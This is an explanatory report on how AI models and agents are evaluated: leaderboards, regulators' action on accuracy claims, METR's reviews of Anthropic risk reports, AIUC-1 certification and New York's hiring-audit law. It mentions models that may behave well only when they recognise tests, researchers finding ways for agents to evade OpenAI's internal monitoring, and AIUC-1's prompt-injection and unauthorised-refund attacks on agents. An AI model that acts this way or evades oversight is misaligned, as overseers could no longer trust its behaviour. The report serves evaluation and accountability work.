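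Gray Swan also works for companies it rates. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's autumn contest. Google's poor results show that being a client doesn't guarantee a good score, but a developer that hires Gray Swan may learn what it tests for, which could give that developer an advantage. The tracker also includes results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to rate its own work there. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, which buyers should read before they rely on the rankings.

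### When an accuracy claim breaks the law

American authorities have acted against some sellers whose figures lacked support. Workado advertised a tool that detects AI-written text as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, said in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. Random guessing would average 50%. According to the FTC, the developers had trained the tool to classify only academic writing, so Workado used a score for a kind of text that the score didn't cover. This resembles a familiar mistake on launch pages. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any such accuracy claim, keep that evidence and notify customers.

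Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate. Somebody would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to support the advertised rate at the usual 95% confidence level. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024. It agreed to explain to customers how it defines and calculates such figures, or have an independent auditor check them.

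Neither settlement included a fine, and both concerned specific numbers that the authorities could check against evidence. A true score from a favorable benchmark, with the settings in a footnote, is much harder to challenge, so buyers can't count on regulators to catch selective reporting.

### Using a score to make a shortlist

Published scores are still useful because no shop can run its own tests on every model. According to 极客公园, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026 at $26.54 per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 at about $4 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. The shop's costs will differ because its tasks are shorter, but the price gap is large enough to justify trying the two cheaper models first and adding Fable 5.2 only if both fail the shop's own test.

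A public score can also rule a product out. If a model does badly on several independent tests that resemble the buyer's work, the seller should have to explain why the buyer's results would be better. Before a score does more than that, the buyer should ask the seller:

- Is the version that earned the score the one for sale? The seller should give the exact model name and date, and say which prompt, tools and harness the testers used.
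- What does it score at the price in the offer? If the published figure came from maximum effort and the offer assumes a cheaper setting, the buyer needs the score for the cheaper setting.
- How many variants and runs were there, and what happened to the other results? One new run of the chosen version, on tasks that played no part in choosing it, is worth more than the best of 20 old ones.
- Which tasks and rivals are missing? Results for each task let the buyer recalculate the score with the exclusions put back, or for refund requests alone.
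- Who wrote the test, who could see the answers, and who paid? This matters just as much when the seller shows a report it commissioned or a certificate.
- Will the seller accept a minimum score on the buyer's own tasks as a condition of the contract? A seller may reasonably refuse to guarantee results that depend on the buyer's documents. It has less reason to refuse a trial on 200 of the shop's past requests, graded by the shop's staff.

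## What outside evaluators do, and on whose terms

A seller can answer several of a buyer's questions with a report from an outside evaluator. The report's value depends on the agreement behind it, which the seller usually helps write. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good example because METR publishes its terms along with its findings. The reviews deal with catastrophic risk rather than refunds, but the steps are much the same.

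### From the contract to the published report

Suppose the shop wants to license its support agent to other retailers, and hires a testing firm to evaluate the agent first.

A testing firm paid by the company whose system it evaluates could lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report. METR partly avoids this problem. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). But AI companies also give METR access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that relies on such support has something to lose even if it isn't paid.

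Next, the two sides agree on the scope. If the shop knows its agent guesses about warranties, it can ask for a test of refunds only. The report would be accurate, but a washing machine retailer would learn nothing about the fault most likely to hurt it. Several of METR's reviews assess one section of an Anthropic report, so they start from Anthropic's choice of threats and arguments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* more broadly assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

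Access determines which faults the testers can find. Testers who have only the chat window see only what the agent tells customers, so they will miss any fault that leaves the reply unchanged, as Mohammadi's LLM judge did. The logs show whether the agent paid the refund, and staff can explain why a rule exists. Internal data, such as complaints and old test results, reveals problems the shop already knows about.

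The client can also limit the testing by allowing little time or supplying most of the evidence itself. For Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model through its programming interface for 10 business days and ran a small number of tests. Its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all of which came from Anthropic. Spot checks are a weak defence against bad figures. If a client had inflated 10 of 212 scores and the evaluator reran 10 at random, it would have only about a 39% chance of picking even one of the inflated ones. (Nothing suggests that Anthropic inflated any.)

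The client then reads the draft. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Mythos 5.1, and METR approved the final text. This review can correct mistakes, but a client with a veto can also block the report's publication. Readers of a published report can't know how many others the client has blocked. A developer that hired three testing firms and published only the most favorable report would gain in the same way as one that published only the best of several scores.

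The client can also narrow the result at publication, by releasing a summary without the limitations or by printing "independently tested" in a brochure. Unless the contract specifies who must fix the faults and pay for a new test, the client can then ship the same agent unchanged.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims or behaviour their developer did not intend. Anthropic judged this risk to be low as of July. Its argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities they could use in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm misalignment could otherwise cause.

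METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

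Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. Their agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a low-risk verdict that depends on July's capabilities is weak evidence about a stronger model. Similarly, if the shop's agent can't refund more than $50, a bad decision costs little, however poor the agent's judgement, but it could cost far more once the shop raises the limit to $5,000.

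They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. The second point is damaging because a "low risk" verdict is weak evidence of safety if the methods often return it for dangerous models too. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous, and that the methods always return "low risk" for a safe model. If they also return "low risk" for 60% of dangerous models, the verdict should lower the reader's suspicion only to about 3%. If they do so for just 5%, the same published verdict should lower it to about 0.3%.

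Anthropic supports its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely with four lines of evidence, but in its own headings it says that two of them make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify more confidence than any one alone, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaved well whenever it noticed a test could undermine several lines of evidence at once.

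Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have discovered the mistake. Even this light review corrected that impression, although readers have to rely on METR's account of what the examples show.

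### Agreement for reasons outside the report

In earlier reviews too, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising the case for it. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

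METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. It published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original to readers. Publishing the original is good practice because otherwise a client could fix the faults during the review and the public would never learn that an outsider had to find them.

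The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that Anthropic's case depended substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR's (2026) review of a separate Anthropic report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developer, followed the same pattern. In March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from weeks of public use without a major incident.

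This is sound evidence about Opus 4.6, but if the main reason to think a model safe is that the public has used it for weeks without a disaster, that reason isn't available when deciding whether to release it. A press officer could truthfully write that METR agreed with Anthropic in all three reviews, and leave out that METR found the written case inadequate in two of them and weak in places in the third.

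### Redactions and a desk in the office

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and linked it to a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up its veto but can still demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

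The terms have varied a good deal from one engagement to the next:

| Engagement | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores and answers from Anthropic, one interview, 10 business days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information |
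| Embedded team, terms announced October 2026 | Laptops, offices and internal tools | Redact narrow categories; no veto |

The November work shows that better access doesn't guarantee a more informative publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced three weeks before. METR could at least disclose that its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

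With this access, METR also reviewed another section of the August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the July models. It is unclear whether METR's findings prompted the statement.

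Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to decline the work under the standards that apply to accountants.

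Gyges seems right about authority, since none of the published terms lets METR stop a release. The charge of closeness is harder to assess. METR has repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do, but outsiders can't tell whether a more distant evaluator would have been harsher.

An evaluator without authority can still change what a developer does. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that when the testing began OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models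 at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The researchers had found a specific gap that engineers could close, which gave them more to work with than a verdict on an argument such as "far from adequate", even though that verdict is fair.

### Testing ordinary business applications

Most outside testing doesn't need to settle whether a model might cause a catastrophe. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers' methods included sets of test questions, deliberate attempts to make an application misbehave, simulated inputs and LLM judges.

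The organisers drew four lessons. Testers should first work out which risks matter for the particular application, since a hospital and a bank face different risks. They should not expect suitable test data to exist already. Checking only the final output may miss faults in earlier steps. LLM judges are useful but need careful design and human checks.

These lessons closely match what firms learn when they test their own products, which suggests that an outside tester has few special methods. It adds independence from the people who built the application. The pilot is weaker evidence about that independence, because the organisations volunteered and the two sides had to cooperate to design the tests. The organisers also want the market for AI testing to grow. Because the pilot aimed to find out how to test, it doesn't show how often an outside tester's results stop a release.

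Still, such testers have a large advantage over METR because they can usually check the answer. If the agent pays a refund that the policy forbids, the payment record proves it, and the tester can count such errors in 500 conversations. METR has to judge the likelihood of something that has never happened, using evidence that even Anthropic's researchers find hard to interpret. A client can narrow both kinds of evaluation, but a retailer can repeat the refund test, which hardly anyone can do with METR's evaluation.

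Few well-known agents come with any public evidence of outside testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found no information about third-party testing for 23 of 30 prominent agents, and no published internal safety results for 25. Some of those developers may have hired testers and kept the reports private, but that helps a buyer little more than no test. Public evidence of outside testing is probably even rarer among the thousands of smaller products, whose developers are less able to afford evaluators.

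### Making evaluators more independent

*Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, treats independence as a matter of degree, which fits METR better than a simple yes or no. METR takes no fee for some of its work and publishes criticism, but it depends on Anthropic for access and has no power to compel anything. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to say how free tokens fit with the criterion on dependence.

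The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse to handle both accreditation and funding for evaluators. If the shop paid a common body, and that body chose the testing firm, the firm would no longer lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. The shop also couldn't hire three firms and hide two of the reports. Much would depend on who ran the clearinghouse, since one that got most of its money from large developers could have the same conflict of interest.

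Even an evaluator with separate, guaranteed funding can't examine logs that the developer refuses to show. The agreement would also have to cover what the evaluator may see and publish. The new terms between Anthropic and METR are a better model for that than the old ones.

The objection developers raise most readily is confidentiality, and it has some merit. Anthropic points out that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards this way, because other researchers have to rely on judgements they can't examine. The two positions are closer for ordinary products. The shop has little reason to hide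 how many refunds its agent got wrong, even if it has to keep customers' addresses private.

A shortage of qualified evaluators is probably the harder constraint for the most advanced systems. Six people can't examine everything a company of Anthropic's size does, and anyone with the skills to assess its models could also work for a developer. Accreditation might make the shortage worse at first by excluding people, and it requires a standard to judge evaluators against. Cotra observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models would try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. An accreditor could therefore check an evaluator's finances and conflicts of interest, but not whether its methods work. The task is easier for business applications, where certificates for agents, such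 as AIUC-1, already come with a standard to test against.

Cost matters most to small firms. Suppose a tester needs ten minutes to grade each conversation and charges $60 an hour. Grading 500 conversations would cost about $5,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. The shop's friendlier tone would have cost it roughly that much in four months, so one outside test might pay for itself if it caught a mistake of that size, but a new test for every change to the prompt would not.

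The shop could instead have an outside tester check the shop's own testing. The tester could draw 200 conversations at random from the shop's logs, grade them without seeing the shop's grades, and compare the two sets of grades. At the same rates, this would cost about $2,000. It would show whether the shop's grades can be trusted, and the shop could keep using them for each release. The tester, not the shop, would have to draw the sample, and the contract should let the tester publish the result even if it embarrasses the shop.

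## What a certificate for an AI agent attests

A retailer considering licensing the shop's support agent may ask whether the agent has a certificate, and the shop could answer with any of three documents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the shop has a process for managing AI, and a SOC 2 report would show that its controls worked over a period. Of the three, only AIUC-1, a newer certificate for agents, would show that someone had tried to trick the agent into paying refunds it shouldn't.

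### What each document covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, division of responsibilities and handling of risk. The shop could follow the standard faithfully and still approve an agent that overpays one refund in fifty. Fin's *Evaluate AI Agent Security* makes a similar point about how agents behave under attack, although Fin sells an agent with an AIUC-1 certificate and so gains from the comparison.

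SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of a service provider's controls. A comment letter to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, lists its subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Fini, another seller of support agents, says the fuller version, Type II, tests whether security controls worked over six to twelve months. The report could show that only authorised staff changed the agent's prompt between January and December, without showing what the agent told customers. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, is revising the criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027. KPMG expects the new version to cover AI.

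| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type II | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the organisation manages AI | The organisation's controls | One agent and the controls around it |
| Period | Three years, with yearly checks | Six to twelve months in the past | Twelve months, with tests every three |
| Who sets the rules for assessors | ISO/IEC and national accreditation bodies | AICPA | AIUC, which also wrote the standard |

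ISO/IEC (2025) published the rules for ISO/IEC 42001's certifiers as a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on 7 July 2025. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) explains that they add to the general rules for certifiers and are meant to ensure that assessors are competent to judge organisations that develop or use AI. ANAB, an American accreditation body, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, so some certifiers worked for about ten months without the new rules.

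### How the shop would get an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The start-up launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification for agents, as Fortune (2025) reported. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls. Half the controls are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does. (Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.)

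The shop first chooses which agent to have certified. Firms with several agents typically start with the riskiest, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, but the choice is the vendor's. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows the audit covers, as the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. If the shop left out its refund tool, the certificate would be genuine but nearly useless to the retailer.

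AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, does propose a definition. It defines an agent as software that pursues a goal set from outside and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. Adding this definition to the standard would settle whether the refund assistant is an agent, but not whether the shop has to submit it.

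Next, AIUC's staff compare the agent and the shop's policies with the requirements, and help the shop fix any gaps. AIUC then attacks the live system, trying to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions that an attacker hid in a message (prompt injection). Finally, an accredited auditor reviews the evidence. Schellman estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks.

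Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear says the auditor does. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes the report. Schellman's account is probably more reliable, since it comes from a joint announcement with AIUC. Another auditor, the British standards company BSI, offers an audit of operational controls only, such as policies and processes.

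### What the rules require

An unofficial copy of the standard on myctrl.tools gives the wording of individual requirements. *Third-party testing for hallucinations* (D002) requires a firm to have outside experts test for invented answers at least every three months. The firm must keep records of the experts' qualifications and independence, and the test report must cover the method, the findings and the schedule for repairs. *Third-party testing of tool calls* (D004) sets a parallel rule for agents that take unauthorised actions, open restricted information or make decisions outside their remit.

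D002 sets no maximum rate of invented answers. On its own, the rule would allow an agent that made up a warranty in 5% of tests, provided the shop documented the problem and tracked a repair. AIUC may well apply its own pass marks, but a buyer can't find them in this rule or confirm that they were set before the test.

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board uses unauthorised refunds as its example. The firm seeking certification shows that its agent can use only approved tools and has a transaction limit. The firm also records every tool call, and it may choose to require human approval for sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to obtain unauthorised refunds, and the report gives the criteria for passing, the findings, the fixes and the result of a retest.

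AIUC adds that the institution using the agent, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is sensible, but it leaves the retailer to decide how many wrong refunds to tolerate.

### Retests and failures

The certificate lasts twelve months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says it stays valid only with technical testing at least every three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

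Quarterly tests are frequent for a certificate but infrequent for software. If a fault appears at a random time and lasts less than three months, the chance that a test falls while it is live is

chance = days the fault lasts / 91

The three changes that made Claude Code worse lasted 34, 15 and 4 days, which would give chances of 37%, 16% and 4%. (Those faults affected the quality of the work, so AIUC-1's tests might have missed them on any day.)

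AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after any material change, which would include a new prompt like the shop's shorter one. Limebear describes AIUC-1's retests as quarterly and doesn't mention any retests after a change, so the retailer would be wise to require them in its contract.

It is also unclear what happens if the agent fails. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), from a company that sells attack testing, says AIUC has not published a repair procedure or a grace period. Mindgard believes a failed retest puts the certificate at risk. That seems likely, but D002 only requires the vendor to test every three months, not to pass.

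There appears to be no public count of refusals, failed retests or withdrawn certificates. The announcements by KPMG and Fieldguide report passes, and neither Zeltser nor Mindgard cites a named failure. The lack of reported failures doesn't show that every agent passes, because AIUC helps vendors close gaps before it tests them, and outsiders can't tell a vendor that gave up halfway from one that never applied.

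A public registry could help buyers. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributed to AIUC-1, began letting certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its STAR Registry. But the companies add the mark themselves. Buyers would also learn more if the registry showed expired and withdrawn certificates.

### How much the tests prove

ElevenLabs reports 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category on average. Limebear doesn't say how many the agent failed. Even if it passed all 417 tests in a category, and the tests were independent, that would rule out only failure rates above about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. Mindgard explains that AIUC-1's scenarios include many versions of the same attack, so 417 tests may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. An attacker can also try something the tests don't include.

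KPMG's certified agent went through more than 900 tests. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, which doesn't rule out minor ones. She called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that doesn't eliminate risk, and said that not every agent needs one.

The retailer should ask the vendor for the private audit report, which contains the useful detail. According to Limebear, a vendor that passes gets this full breakdown of the results, along with a certificate and a badge for its sales and marketing material. Zeltser recommends checking the safety and societal sections in particular, because some of their requirements can be met with documents alone. Mindgard says the safety section does require live attacks, and the report would show what the testers did in this case.

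### AIUC's interest in the result

Zeltser's most serious criticism is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), based on an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

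The vendor's freedom to pick its auditor is a weaker objection, since SOC 2 works the same way. It isn't a harmless practice there either. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility, and RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) warns that the market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed that accounting firm. (RISCPoint sells compliance services, so it gains if buyers distrust its competitors.)

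AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and also accredits its auditors. By contrast, BSI holds accreditations for its ISO/IEC 42001 work from three national bodies, none of which wrote that standard. An AIUC-1 auditor who thought AIUC's tests were poor would have to criticise the company that accredits it.

AIUC's help with repairs is also a problem. By Schellman's description, AIUC helps vendors with their safeguards and then tests those safeguards. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), argues in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. Desai was writing about evaluators of AI developers and praises AIUC-1 in the same article. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor.

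AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, they present standards, audits and insurance as parts of one system for building confidence in AI. The insurance argument has some force because a rating agency, unlike an insurer, doesn't pay when a bond it rated defaults, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much AIUC would lose.

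AIUC itself probably loses little directly when an insured agent leads to a claim. Mindgard cites reports that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices policies for a licensed carrier, which pays the claims, and earns a commission that may include a bonus when claims are low. Mindgard names Beazley as one such carrier.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the premium is $100,000, the commission 15% and the bonus 5%. If the agent causes a $1 million loss, the carrier pays $1 million, while AIUC loses its $5,000 bonus and keeps its $15,000 commission. On that one policy, AIUC would earn more by certifying the agent than by refusing it, even if it knew a claim was coming. The carrier has to provide the restraint, and it could stop working with AIUC after a few such losses. That is a serious threat to a young company, but it takes time, and it depends on the carrier being able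 to tell whether poor testing or chance caused the losses.

The incentive also applies only to some vendors and faults. A certified vendor that buys no policy can't cause AIUC an insurance loss. The ElevenLabs policy covers financial loss from invented answers and data leaks, so AIUC has less money at stake if an agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who never file a claim.

Certified companies also have a stake in the standard. ElevenLabs advises on the requirements for voice agents, and Fieldguide sells a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits. It makes sense to consult people who run agents, because they know how agents fail, but these companies benefit from the certificate's reputation.

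### Who has one

| Company | Announced | Described as the first certified |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | By February 2026 | Voice AI company |
| Fieldguide | 6 May 2026 | AI platform for audit and advisory work |
| KPMG | 27 August 2026 | Big Four accounting firm |
| BlackLine | 18 November 2026 | Agentic financial operations platform |

The last column suggests how companies use the certificate in publicity. *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) names Schellman as Fieldguide's auditor, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the most recent case. KPMG (2026) says that Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable also hold certificates. Limebear adds Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site whose voice agent runs on ElevenLabs' platform, which brings the total to at least nine.

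Immobiliare.it earned its certificate in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests. ElevenLabs says that its customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Reusing that work could be efficient, since a shared platform needs the same safeguards for every customer. But the remaining requirements deserve most of a buyer's attention, because each customer's prompt, documents and tools are different.

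KPMG's certificate covers only one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's staff to record their expertise. It is unlikely to be the riskiest agent at a firm of KPMG's size.

Lists of AIUC-1's supporters can make adoption look wider than it is. Mindgard names Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the companies that signed up early, but elsewhere describes them as contributors to the standard. The consortium behind the standard grew from more than 60 security leaders in February 2026 to more than 250 in August, but membership doesn't mean a member's agents have passed any test.

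The number of auditors is growing too. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation in May, and Sensiba (2026) full accreditation in November.

The biggest endorsement came on 19 October 2026, when the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. According to Desai, whose firm provides both services, it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

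The combination would fill a gap for the retailer, since SOC 2 can show who was able to change the agent and AIUC-1 can show how the agent behaved under attack. The word "independent" is harder to accept without more detail, because AIUC still has an interest in the technical tests even if an accountant examines the shop's controls, and the AICPA's members also stand to gain new work.

### When a certificate affects a decision

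Certification can improve an agent before anybody issues a certificate, because the vendor has to close the gaps that AIUC finds. If the shop had no limit on refunds and added one to qualify, both the shop and its customers would be safer. Such fixes are probably the most common effect of certification, but vendors don't say in their announcements what they had to change, so outsiders can't tell a major repair from new paperwork.

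The certificate might also affect purchasing. Schellman says buyers increasingly include AI governance in their vendor evaluations, and Limebear says AIUC-1 may appear in security questionnaires. Both work for companies that benefit from such demand, and neither names a buyer that rejected an agent because it lacked the certificate. Zeltser thinks demand from buyers would be the clearest reason to get one, but adds that early adoption also helps a vendor shape discussions of security. The second reason applies even if no buyer ever requires the certificate.

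Insurance provides the best evidence that certification has a concrete consequence. Limebear says that certification made coverage available for agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, so the test result affected whether somebody could buy a policy. The result would matter more if a poor retest raised the premium or suspended cover until the vendor fixed the fault.

The wider insurance market may be moving in that direction. *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that commercial insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when setting premiums and terms. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that transactions by autonomous agents could change underwriting and pricing. Neither development shows that insurers already base prices on test results, because an insurer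 can charge more for an agent that moves money without testing the agent.

The retailer can set its own terms without waiting for insurers. Its contract with the shop could name the agent version and tools that the certificate must cover, require the shop to share each quarterly report, and let the retailer switch off automatic refunds if the agent issues a refund during a test that the policy forbids. The shop would then have a reason to fix the fault that week, whatever AIUC decided about the certificate.

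## What laws and supervisors require, and how far they are followed

The shop can decide whether to seek a private certificate. A company that screens job applicants in New York or sells an AI medical device in the United States has less choice, because a law or a regulator specifies what it must test. Few of these rules would cover an agent that handles refunds, but they show what happens when evaluation is compulsory.

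### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as software that scores CVs. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates.

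New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then compares the groups:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 105 of 300 women. The rates are 50% and 35%, so the ratio for women is 0.70. American regulators and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes this ratio complies with the law's publication requirement and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

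The required calculation also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. A program that chose candidates by tossing a coin would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers that use the same vendor's tool can pool their data, so an employer's published ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

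Candidates have less choice than the law's notices might suggest. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. But *Null Compliance* points out that the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it, so a candidate who distrusts the tool may only be able to apply elsewhere.

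### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

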